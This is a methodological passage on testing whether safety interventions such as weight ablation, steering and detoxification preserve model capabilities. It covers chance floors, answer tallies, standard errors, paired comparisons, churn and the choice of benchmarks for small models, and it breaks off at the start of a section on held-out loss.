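A model can be at the floor on one test even if it is strong on others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied models' tendency to defer to a user's false beliefs. They reduced it by setting 1,000 selected weights to zero, and compared this with two prompts that discourage sycophancy, with activation steering and with zeroing random weights. To look for side effects they ran twelve tests. These are four of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

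| Condition | RTE | BoolQ | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53.1 | 85.0 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| Selected weights zeroed | 53.1 | 84.4 | 57.7 | 61.6 |
| Random weights zeroed | 53.1 | 85.0 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| "Reflective" prompt | 52.7 | 74.6 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| "Assertive" prompt | 52.7 | 80.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Activation steering | 52.7 | 79.4 | 45.0 | 21.6 |

Llama's score on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, hardly changes across the six conditions. The standard evaluation set has 277 items, and *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) gives 52.7%, or 146 items, as the score for always choosing the more common answer. Llama got either 146 or 147 items (53.1%) right in each condition, and a model could get the same scores by choosing that answer every time or nearly every time.

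A matching score doesn't prove that the model gave a constant answer, since a model that varied its answers could also get 146 items right. Counting how often it gave each answer would settle the question. But a model that was comparing the sentences would be unlikely to stay within one item of the same total while its BoolQ score fell by 10 points and its TriviaQA score by 41. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the other model in the study, also scored exactly 52.7% in five of the six conditions.

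Llama's 85.0% on BoolQ shows that it can read a passage and answer a yes/no question about it, so the problem with RTE probably lies in the prompt or the scoring. A model's size doesn't guarantee that it will score above chance, so a preservation check should include the unmodified model's score on every task.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that zeroing the selected weights left general capabilities largely intact. RTE adds no support for this conclusion, but BoolQ, MMLU and TriviaQA support it well enough without RTE. Scores on all three fell sharply under at least one of the other treatments, so these benchmarks can detect damage, and the scores barely changed when the selected weights were zeroed.

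### Using a tally of answers to explain a suspicious score

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, include a capability table for six models. Each model took MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, without steering and then with steering along three behaviours in both directions. The researchers describe performance as "virtually unchanged". Here are the MMLU results for four of the models:

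| Model | Unsteered | Range when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 22.0 | 22.0 to 22.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 |

Gemma's MMLU score is 22.0% in all seven conditions, which is below chance. Steering did affect the model somewhat, since its TriviaQA score moved by up to 1.1 points. A model that always chose A would score 22.9% on MMLU, so one likely explanation is that Gemma gave the same answer to nearly every question. Another is that the evaluator's script couldn't extract an answer from many replies and marked them wrong. In either case, the MMLU score can't support a claim that steering preserved the model's capabilities.

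Qwen2.5-7B has a different problem. Its score rose by as much as 12.3 points under steering, and without steering it was 20 points behind a smaller model from the same family. It is unlikely that pushing a model towards a personality trait taught it academic subjects. A change in how often it gave a usable answer is more plausible. If r is the share of replies that the script can read, and it marks the rest wrong, the formula becomes

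score = r × [c + (1 − c)k]

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B is right on 66% of the questions where the script finds an answer. If the script can extract an answer from 70% of the replies, the score is 46.2%. If steering makes the replies tidier and that share rises to 88%, the score rises to 58.1% with no change in knowledge. The 70% and 88% are invented, but the resulting scores are close to the published ones. Messier replies could also lower the score without any loss of knowledge, and tidier replies could hide a real loss.

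A tally would separate these explanations. For each condition, the evaluator counts how often the model chose A, B, C and D and how often the script found no answer, then sets these counts beside the correct answers:

- If nearly all the answers are one letter, the score will match that letter's share of the correct answers, and the test has measured nothing else.
- If many replies have no readable answer, the evaluator should fix the prompt or the script and run the test again. Accuracy on the readable replies alone is a useful clue but can mislead, because the model may fail to answer the harder questions more often.
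- If the letters are mixed and accuracy is still about 25%, the model probably can't do the test in this format.

Uneven use of the answer letters is not enough to dismiss a score. Malik and colleagues' original model chose D on 59% of MMLU questions and still got 44.7% right. After further training, their compressed model chose A for 48% of its answers, down from 99%, but its accuracy was still only 24.3%.

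The table also shows that each of the four Qwen models has the same TriviaQA score in every condition. The 7B version, for example, scores 18.0 all seven times. Steering usually changes at least a few written answers, so it may not have been active during those runs. Comparing the raw replies would show this, because they would normally be identical word for word if steering was off.

Of the four models, only Llama-2-7B has an MMLU result that looks like ordinary damage. It started 34.6 points above chance and lost up to 8.5 points, about a quarter of that margin. Li and colleagues count this among the results they call "virtually unchanged".

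### Recomputing the accuracy losses in UniDetox

*UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detoxification method that works across models. The method trains a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, generates text to which the original GPT-2 XL assigns a much higher probability than the toxic copy does, and fine-tunes other models on that text. The paper reports MMLU accuracy for two learning rates, which control the size of each training update.

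Whether 25% is the right floor depends on how they scored the answers. They compared the texts of the answers, not their letters, so the score from always choosing the same letter is not a relevant baseline. For each answer, they divided the probability of its text after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", then took the option with the highest ratio. The division also cancels much of the advantage that an answer gets from being common or short. If a model ignored the question and the examples, all four ratios would be about 1 and the choice would be arbitrary. So 25% is a reasonable floor, though running the test with the questions removed would establish it better.

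| Model | Unmodified | Lower learning rate | Above-chance score lost | Higher learning rate | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 32.07 | 30.57 | 21% | 31.42 | 9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 34.36 | 34.10 | 3% | 30.18 | 45% |
| Falcon-7B | 39.32 | 33.57 | 40% | 33.96 | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.74 | 37.30 | 27% | 36.25 | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 43.44 | 34.55 | 48% | 36.32 | 39% |

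Lu and colleagues write that the method kept accuracy "comparable to the base model", but they make this claim only about GPT-2 XL, whose largest drop was 1.5 points. The unmodified GPT-2 XL scored only 7.07 points above chance, so it lost about 21% of its above-chance score. Falcon-7B lost 5.75 of its 14.32 points above chance, or about 40%. Falcon-7B's loss is almost four times GPT-2 XL's in raw points, but about twice as large as a share of above-chance score.

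These percentages depend on the floor, the score a model could get without reading the questions. With a floor of 27%, GPT-2 XL's loss would be 30% and Falcon's 47%. With a floor of 23%, they would be 17% and 35%. Falcon's loss is substantial in every case.

Most of the loss in Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B probably came from training on text from a weaker model, GPT-2 XL. As a comparison, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GPT-2 XL text that had not been selected for low toxicity. In the same tables, Falcon-7B fell to 34.49% and Llama-2-7B to 37.75%, nearly as far as with the detoxifying text.

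### Tests with a floor of zero

On an exact-match test, the model must write the answer itself, and the answer counts only if it matches the reference. Guessing almost never succeeds, so the chance score is practically zero, and damage can lower the model's score almost that far. This is why Llama's TriviaQA score could fall from 62.4% to 21.6% when Shapira and colleagues steered the model.

Even when the chance score is zero, a benchmark is a poor test for damage if the unmodified model scores close to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Malik and colleagues' unmodified model scored 4.0% and their compressed model scored 2.0%. If real, that drop would be half the model's measurable ability, but it is only 2 points and could easily be noise.

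If a test gives partial credit, a meaningless answer can score above zero, so that baseline needs to be measured. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) asks models to decrypt messages, and it also scores meaningless filler text as if it were a model's answer. The filler got about zero on exact match and on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, but 0.18 to 0.19 on a measure of character-by-character similarity. A model's similarity score of 0.20 would therefore be barely above the filler's, and it could hardly drop even if a safety intervention damaged the model's ability to decrypt. The same check is easy to run for any similarity measure.

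### How averaging hides a loss

Many papers combine their benchmarks into one average. Scores already at chance can't fall, so including them dilutes any loss on the other tasks. Suppose a paper averages seven tasks, and the unmodified model scores 14 points above chance on two of them and at chance on the other five. If the intervention lowers the two above-chance scores by 7 points each, the model has lost half of the above-chance performance the seven tasks could measure, but the average falls by only (7 + 7) / 7 = 2 points.

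Averaging can make a loss look smaller even when the unmodified model scores above chance on most of the tasks. When Shapira and colleagues steered Llama, its TriviaQA score fell by nearly two-thirds, but the average over all twelve tests would have fallen only from 64.8 to 57.4. They published every score separately, so the TriviaQA loss is easy to see. MMLU itself combines 57 subjects, and a model with an overall score of 35% may be far above chance in some and at chance in the rest.

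Correcting each task for chance before averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a task at chance still adds about zero to the average both before and after the intervention. Averaging the percentage losses is worse, because if chance is 25% and the unmodified model scored 28%, a random drop of 1 point counts as a loss of a third. It is better to leave such tasks out of the average, choosing them by the unmodified model's scores alone, and to print every task's score next to its chance level and constant-answer score. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) compares its models' accuracy with both chance and the constant-answer score.

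## Working out how large a loss the test could have found

A model that scores 28% on four-option questions can lose only 3 points before it reaches chance, which is 25%. Whether a 1,000-question test would reveal that loss depends on the noise floor, which is how much the score moves when the model's ability has not changed. The noise floor determines the minimum detectable drop, which is the smallest true loss the test would usually reveal. If the minimum detectable drop is larger than the model's margin above chance, an unchanged score is very weak evidence that the intervention did no harm.

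### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have written. The score estimates the model's accuracy on that larger set. If the questions are independent and every answer is either right or wrong, a score p on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

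For a score of 28% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000) = 0.0142, or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 25.2% to 30.8%. The model could therefore have anywhere from 0.2 to 5.8 points to lose before it reaches chance at 25%.

The interval relies on a normal approximation that works badly on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 0 of 20 questions right has a calculated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. This matters for exact-match tests, where weak models often score zero.

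Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that runs from 0% to 16% for a score of 0 out of 20. They accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions. Even with 100 questions, the two formulas differ little for a score like 28%, where the Wilson interval is 20.1% to 37.5% and the usual one is 19.2% to 36.8%. Both intervals are far too wide to reveal a 3-point loss.

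### Comparing two scores

A preservation table compares two scores, and each has its own error. If the models answered different questions, or if a reader has only the published totals, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the intervention destroyed everything the model knew, its true accuracy would fall by 3 points to 25%. The second score also has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points. A conventional significance test requires an observed gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points. The gap would be that large only about one time in three, so the test would usually miss a total loss of the measured ability.

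A test's power is its chance of detecting a true loss of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. That requires a true loss of 2.80 standard errors of the difference. The significance threshold accounts for 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 allows for sampling error, since an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. The minimum detectable drop is therefore 2.80 × SE(difference). In this example it is 5.5 points, which is more than the 3 points the model could lose.

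Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions each model must answer to detect a given drop:

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / drop²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true accuracies. Detecting the fall from 28% to 25% takes about 3,400 questions. Detecting a loss of half the ability, from 28% to 26.5%, takes about 13,800, which is nearly all of MMLU's 14,042. Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions. A one-sided test, which can detect only losses, needs about a fifth fewer.

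A reader can apply the same arithmetic to a published table. RTE has 277 items, so the minimum detectable drop for a model scoring near 53% is about 12 points. RTE therefore could not have revealed moderate damage to GPT-2 Small, even if the model had started several points above chance.

### Pairing the answers question by question

The unmodified and changed models normally answer the same questions, and this allows a more sensitive comparison. Let a be the share of questions that go from right to wrong after the intervention, and b the share that go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is a − b, and the churn is a + b. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect neither figure. The paired standard error is

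SE(paired) = √((churn − drop²) / n)

Say that 80 of the 1,000 questions go from right to wrong and 60 go from wrong to right. The score falls from 28% to 26% and the churn is 14%. The paired standard error is 1.2 points, so the 2-point drop is 1.7 standard errors. Without pairing, the same drop is only 1.0 standard errors.

Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends pairing wherever it is practicable. The size of the gain depends on how much the models overlap in which questions they get right. With 14% churn, detecting a loss of half the ability takes about 4,900 questions instead of 13,800. With the original 1,000 questions, the minimum detectable drop is still 3.3 points, slightly more than the model's entire margin above chance.

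Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. That figure doesn't apply to weak models marked right or wrong, because Miller scores each question by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which varies less than a mark of 0 or 1. Miller also puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9, but the stated inputs give 1/12, which would reduce the requirement to about 730 questions. In the 28% example, the corresponding variance is 0.14 with pairing and about 0.39 without it.

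A paired test requires each model's result on every question, but published tables give only totals. An evaluator who has the per-question results can run the test without special software, though *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a small Python library for it. The library can read the output of LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks.

### How much churn to expect

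*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) draws 1,707 paired comparisons from public per-question results. Each compares a compressed model with its original on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points.

In 145 of the comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, which changed about a third of the results without changing the score.

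Churn limits how far the score can have fallen, because a − b can never exceed a + b. If 1% of the results changed, accuracy on the tested questions fell by at most 1 point, though for a model that started 3 points above chance, that could be a third of its measured ability. Churn doesn't measure harm, because when a model has no strong preference between two options, a tiny change in its weights can switch its choice. If the model was guessing, the switch is about as likely to help as to hurt.

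Median churn varied by benchmark, from 14.0% on MMLU to 9.2% on WinoGrande and 4.5% on HellaSwag. It also varied by kind of model. Across all tasks, the median was 13.7% for versions of 2023-era models that volunteers had compressed and 4.8% for one vendor's more recent releases. Singh warns that neither group is a representative sample. The first includes only models that someone chose to submit to a leaderboard, and the vendor evaluated the second itself.

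Another reason for caution in planning a test with these rates is that churn could well be higher in a steered or unlearned model, because steering and unlearning deliberately change a model's behaviour, whereas compression tries to preserve it. A model near chance also has more guesses that could change. If two models guess independently and score 28% and 25%, one will be right and the other wrong on 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 39% of the questions. At that rate, the paired formula gives the same standard error as the unpaired one, so pairing gains nothing.

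Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference on many benchmarks is about the same as the standard error of one score. For a 28% score, that corresponds to churn of about 20%. But Wang lists MMLU near chance as an exception, where the noise was closer to that of independent predictions.

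The table applies these rates to the 28% model.

| Churn | Basis | Minimum detectable drop with 1,000 questions | Questions needed to detect a 1.5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Singh's lower quartile for MMLU | 2.7 points | 3,200 |
| 14% | Singh's median for MMLU | 3.3 points | 4,900 |
| 20% | Wang's rule of thumb | 4.0 points | 7,000 |
| 26% | Singh's upper quartile for MMLU | 4.5 points | 9,000 |
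| 39–40% | Independent guesses | 5.5 points | 13,800 |

A test of 1,000 questions could detect a total loss with 80% power only in the first row, and a total loss would probably change many more results than that row assumes. The safest course is to run both models on a few hundred questions first and use the share of results that differ to plan the full test. Until that share is measured, the last row is the prudent assumption for a model near chance.

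### Questions that come in groups

All these figures hold only if the questions are independent, but some tests ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about separate passages. If the 1,000 questions came from 200 passages, five to a passage, and the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would contain only 200 independent results, and the standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 1.4.

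Miller uses clustered standard errors for the more usual case, where results within a group are only partly alike. For a paired comparison, each question's deviation is the difference d between the two models' marks minus the average difference. A group's total is the sum of its deviations, and the standard error is 1/n times the square root of the sum of the squared group totals. When a group's deviations mostly have the same sign, its total is large and so is the standard error.

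The correction can be large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Why questions are related | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions per passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | The same problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Several questions per passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The number of questions required grows with the square of the standard error, so DROP's threefold increase means about nine times as many questions. These errors are for single scores, and the correction for a difference between two models could be smaller, because a hard passage is hard for both and pairing may therefore remove some of the similarity within groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered and paired intervals are also too narrow on small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented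 the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals for grouped questions at every test size.

### Noise from randomly sampled answers

When a model writes its answers, the program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a second run can give a different score on the same questions. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The two add up:

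total variance = variance of the questions' expected scores + average variance of the answers to each question

Asking each question several times and averaging the marks shrinks the second term but does not change the first. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are collected.

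Wang found that in paired comparisons, prediction noise (variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question) is usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions), so averaging repeated answers can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

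As a shortcut, evaluators often run the whole benchmark five times and report the spread of the scores, which measures only prediction noise. When they score the options by their probabilities, as in most preservation tables, all five runs should give the same result and the spread will be close to zero, but the 1.4-point error from the choice of questions will remain.

A model at chance that makes a fresh random guess each time has an expected score of 25% on every question, so all of its noise is prediction noise, and averaging over repeated answers removes it. If the evaluator instead takes the most probable option, the model makes the same lucky and unlucky choices in every run, and only adding questions reduces the noise.

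Miller's alternative is to record the probability the model gives the correct option instead of marking its top choice right or wrong. This removes prediction noise without repeated runs. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable answer, is a poor substitute. In one of Miller's true/false examples, always taking the more probable answer triples the variance that remains after averaging, from 1/12 to 1/4.

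### Remaking the intervention

The intervention itself could also turn out differently if repeated, and neither kind of noise covers this. A steering vector depends on which example prompts the researchers used. Fine-tuning and unlearning depend on the training data and on a random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of that data. This variation doesn't matter if the claim concerns one particular released model. But a claim that a method preserves capability covers every model the method might produce, and one model is weak evidence for that.

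Singh measured this kind of variation for two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both use a small sample of text, called the calibration sample, to determine how to round a model's weights. Singh drew five calibration samples from one collection of web text, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and used all five with both methods. Singh tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, making eight combinations of model and benchmark.

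In five of the eight cases, changing the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher. For the smallest model on MMLU, the two methods' average scores differed by 1.2 points, but GPTQ's score varied by 4.1 points across the five calibration samples. Using the more variable method for each model, the standard deviation across samples on MMLU was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. On GSM8K, the standard deviation and standard error were similar.

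Averaging the five versions gave a more stable ranking. In six of the eight combinations, the order of the averages changed in fewer than 5% of Singh's resamples, though five samples are too few to estimate this precisely.

The same experiment would be worth running on a safety intervention. If a researcher makes R versions and tests them all on the same questions, the standard error of the average change is roughly

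√(SE(paired)² + s² / R)

where s is the standard deviation of the true accuracy from one version to another. Suppose the paired standard error is 1.2 points and s is 2 points. A single version then gives a total of 2.3 points, and averaging five gives 1.5. Beyond that, adding versions helps less than adding questions.

The size of s is hard to predict. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a question-answering test, significant differences were more common than question and answer noise would produce, while on HellaSwag they were rarer. Singh's ratios come from compression, and steering vectors or unlearning runs could vary more or less.

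### Angular Steering and the 100-question tests

Very short tests save computing time, so they are appealing when an intervention has many settings. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate a model's activations within a chosen plane, and the angle controls how readily the model refuses requests. They tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters every 10 degrees around the circle. To check other abilities at each angle, they used tinyBenchmarks, which has 100 questions from each of six tests: ARC, MMLU, WinoGrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag.

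The suite doesn't report plain accuracy, so its error is harder to calculate. With plain accuracy, a score of 60% on 100 questions would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and an unpaired comparison would have a minimum detectable drop of about 19 points. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, chose the suite's questions using hundreds of earlier models' results on the full tests. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) model, which estimates each question's difficulty and the abilities it requires, and grouped questions with similar profiles. One question represents each group and is weighted by the group's size.

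The final estimate combines the new model's weighted accuracy on those 100 questions with the IRT model's predictions for all the questions the new model wasn't given. Vu and Nguyen ran the suite through LM Evaluation Harness, which returns this combined estimate, according to its *tinyBenchmarks* documentation. The binomial formula is therefore the wrong one to use.

The documentation gives average errors of 1.0 to 2.0 points from the full-benchmark score, depending on the test, with about 1.6 for MMLU. Maia Polo and colleagues also report that the MMLU error stayed within 4 points for all but one of the 99 models in a test group, and the exception had extremely low accuracy. Using 100 random questions would give much larger errors.

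However, these are errors in one model's score, and a preservation claim depends on the difference between two scores. If the errors were independent, the typical error in the difference would be about 1.4 times as large. They may partly cancel, since a steered model shares its weights with the original. But Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions while answering hard ones correctly, because the IRT model was trained on data from models that rarely do this. Damage from steering could produce this pattern. The method worked well on 40 models specialised for fields such as code and biology, but those models were fine-tuned, and the results may not apply to steered ones.

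Vu and Nguyen conclude that steering "effectively preserves benchmark accuracies across the entire steering circle", and note that steered models often beat the unsteered one. The suite is sensitive enough to support part of this. Qwen2.5-3B's scores dropped clearly on all six tests between 160 and 280 degrees, so similar damage to the other models would probably have been visible too. But a loss of 2 points could easily have escaped notice.

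The apparent gains are weak evidence of improvement. For each model and test, all 36 angles are compared with the same unsteered score, so if that score was too low by chance, steering would seem to help at many angles.

The shortcut is less suitable for a model near chance. An average error of 1.6 points is more than half of what the 28% model can lose before it reaches chance, and the one large error in the MMLU test group was for a very weak model. Choosing the questions carefully does not solve this problem. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that very short benchmarks can rank models well overall but still fail to separate those with similar ability. Once a subset was large enough to separate them, randomly chosen questions did about as well as carefully selected ones.

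## Choosing tasks and measures that respond to damage in small models

More questions reduce the noise in a score, but a model that scores 28% on four-option questions can still drop only 3 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. To find damage in such a model, an evaluator needs tasks the model does well, or measures that don't depend on counting right answers.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for benchmarks

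Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a way to tell which benchmarks separate good models from bad ones. They had a particular decision in mind. A developer trains small models on several datasets, picks the dataset that gives the best score, and hopes that it would also be best for a large model. They define three quantities:

- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a set of models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the average score.
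- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by the average of those scores.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

Suppose 25 models score between 40% and 48% on a benchmark, with an average of 44%. The signal is the range divided by the average, 8/44, or 0.18. If one model's last checkpoints average 44% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise is 0.5/44, or 0.011, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 16.

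To test the signal-to-noise ratio, Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 training datasets by the scores of models with 60 to 750 million parameters, then compared this ranking with the one from 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Across benchmarks, it had a correlation of 0.791 with the signal-to-noise ratio but did not correlate with signal alone or noise alone.

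Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points. Checkpoints that close together in training probably differ little in ability, so a gap of that size between the unmodified and changed models in a preservation table is weak evidence of either harm or improvement.

Heineman and colleagues limit their claims to choosing training data and predicting large models' scores. Using their signal-to-noise ratio to choose tests for damage goes beyond those claims, but it is plausible because a test that separates well-trained models from poorly trained ones should often separate an intact model from a damaged one. However, an intervention could damage an ability that hardly depends on the choice of training data. Variation between checkpoints may also differ from variation between repeated unlearning runs, and the ratio ignores the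 chance level. For these reasons, the ratio is better suited to shortlisting tests than to approving them.

For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio was 39.8 for HellaSwag, 28.2 for TriviaQA and 14.5 for MMLU. The lowest ratios among the individual knowledge tasks were 4.9 for BoolQ and 4.8 for OpenBookQA, both of which Goyal and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small. MBPP, a programming test, had a ratio of 0.9, so its noise was larger than its signal. The ratios change with scale. For a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion.

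A larger benchmark can be less reliable than a smaller one. Heineman and colleagues had a language model generate about 30,000 questions, and scores on the full set were noisier than scores on 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

### Tasks that leave a small model room to fall

A model can score at chance on MMLU and still do well on other benchmarks. *Mamba-1.4B*, compared in *Llamba* (2025), scored 24.7% on MMLU, 60.9% on ARC-Easy and 64.4% on LAMBADA. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without the earlier context. There are no answer options, so the chance score is close to zero.

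The table uses the zero-shot scores that *Pythia* reports for its models. The "detectable loss" columns show the minimum detectable drop divided by the model's above-chance score. The drop is calculated with the unpaired formula for the full tests (5,153 passages and 2,376 questions).

| Pythia model | LAMBADA | Detectable loss | ARC-Easy | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.5% | 12% | 37.4% | 32% |
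| 160M | 32.8% | 8% | 43.5% | 22% |
| 410M | 51.6% | 5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| 1B | 56.2% | 5% | 56.9% | 13% |
| 1.4B | 61.6% | 4% | 60.6% | 11% |

Even for the 160-million-parameter model, which is close to GPT-2 Small in size, LAMBADA would usually reveal the loss of a twelfth of the measured ability, whereas ARC-Easy would usually reveal only a loss of more than a fifth. Pairing the answers question by question could make smaller losses detectable on both benchmarks.

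LAMBADA is also useful for steered models because the model has to rank the right word above every other token in its vocabulary. A junk token with a probability of 0.90 therefore makes the answer wrong, whereas a multiple-choice test would not detect it. However, LAMBADA mostly tests the use of context, so a model could lose many facts about science or history and still score almost as well.

LAMBADA scores from different papers are often not comparable. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) counts only the last piece of the final word, while the standard method requires the whole word. The paper warns against comparing its scores with published ones. Scores also depend on the prompt. Mamba-1.4B's score fell from 64.4% to 57.0% when the prompt included ten worked examples. Both models in a preservation check therefore need the same prompt and scoring rule.

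ARC-Easy is the better choice for knowledge, though it covers only school science.

### Grammar tests

BLiMP consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The sisters bake" and "The sisters bakes". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Chance is 50%, and individual people agreed with the answer key 88.6% of the time. According to *BLiMP* (2019), four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all scored about 84%. The smallest GPT-2 can therefore lose about 34 points before reaching chance, more than on any multiple-choice test in its preservation table.

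If a thirteenfold increase in model size makes no difference to BLiMP scores, the benchmark probably measures little of what larger models gain, including factual knowledge. A high BLiMP score after an intervention would therefore be evidence that the model's grammar is intact, but weak evidence about its other capabilities.

The floor may also be higher than 50% in practice. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 61.2%. A damaged model that kept only short word patterns could score about the same, so a fall from 84% to 61% might mean the model had already lost most of its grammar.

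BLiMP's total score can conceal losses because its 12 grammatical categories vary so much in difficulty, so each category is worth reporting separately. GPT-2 Large scored 99.6% on the agreement of pronouns such as "himself" and "herself", but 70.6% on islands, which are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of. The sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for having little structural variety and often making implausible statements. Pairs from the same template are also unlikely to be independent, so the benchmark's 67,000 pairs provide less information than 67,000 independent pairs would.

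### Scoring the answer text instead of the letter

The answer format can make a small model score at chance on questions it partly knows. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, tested 15 models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks in both the lettered format, where the model gives the letter of its answer, and the cloze format, where the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answers. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance in the lettered format but above chance in the cloze format.

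They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. Its MMLU score rose early under cloze scoring, but its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens. The model had apparently learned some of the answers well before it learned to match them to letters.

These are the scores of Pythia-1B with five worked examples in the prompt, all from cloze scoring:

| Task | Chance level | Score | Points above chance |
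|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 63.4% | 38.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20% | 50.9% | 30.9 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 48.0% | 23.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | 68.9% | 18.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 40.4% | 15.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 31.4% | 6.4 |
| MMLU | 25% | 31.1% | 6.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 52.7% | 2.7 |

The first four tasks leave ample room for a loss to show. MMLU leaves little room, but its 14,042 questions partly compensate. An unpaired comparison would usually detect a fall of about 1.6 points, a quarter of MMLU's margin above chance. WinoGrande is nearly useless for this model. Some of these margins may be overstated, because the answer-only baseline can be above chance.

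Cloze scoring doesn't suit every small model. StableLM2-1.6B scored higher on MMLU and ARC-Challenge when it answered with letters, and so did Malik and colleagues' original model on MMLU. Gu and colleagues run both formats and report the better score for each model. This is sensible for ranking models but risky for checking whether an intervention preserved capability. If the intervention destroyed a model's ability to answer with letters, the evaluator would switch to the cloze score, which would hide part of the loss. Evaluators should choose the format using the unmodified model and keep it for the modified one.

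### Loss on held-out text

Accuracy records only whether the right answer came first. Continuous measures use the probabilities themselves, so they can move when no answer changes.

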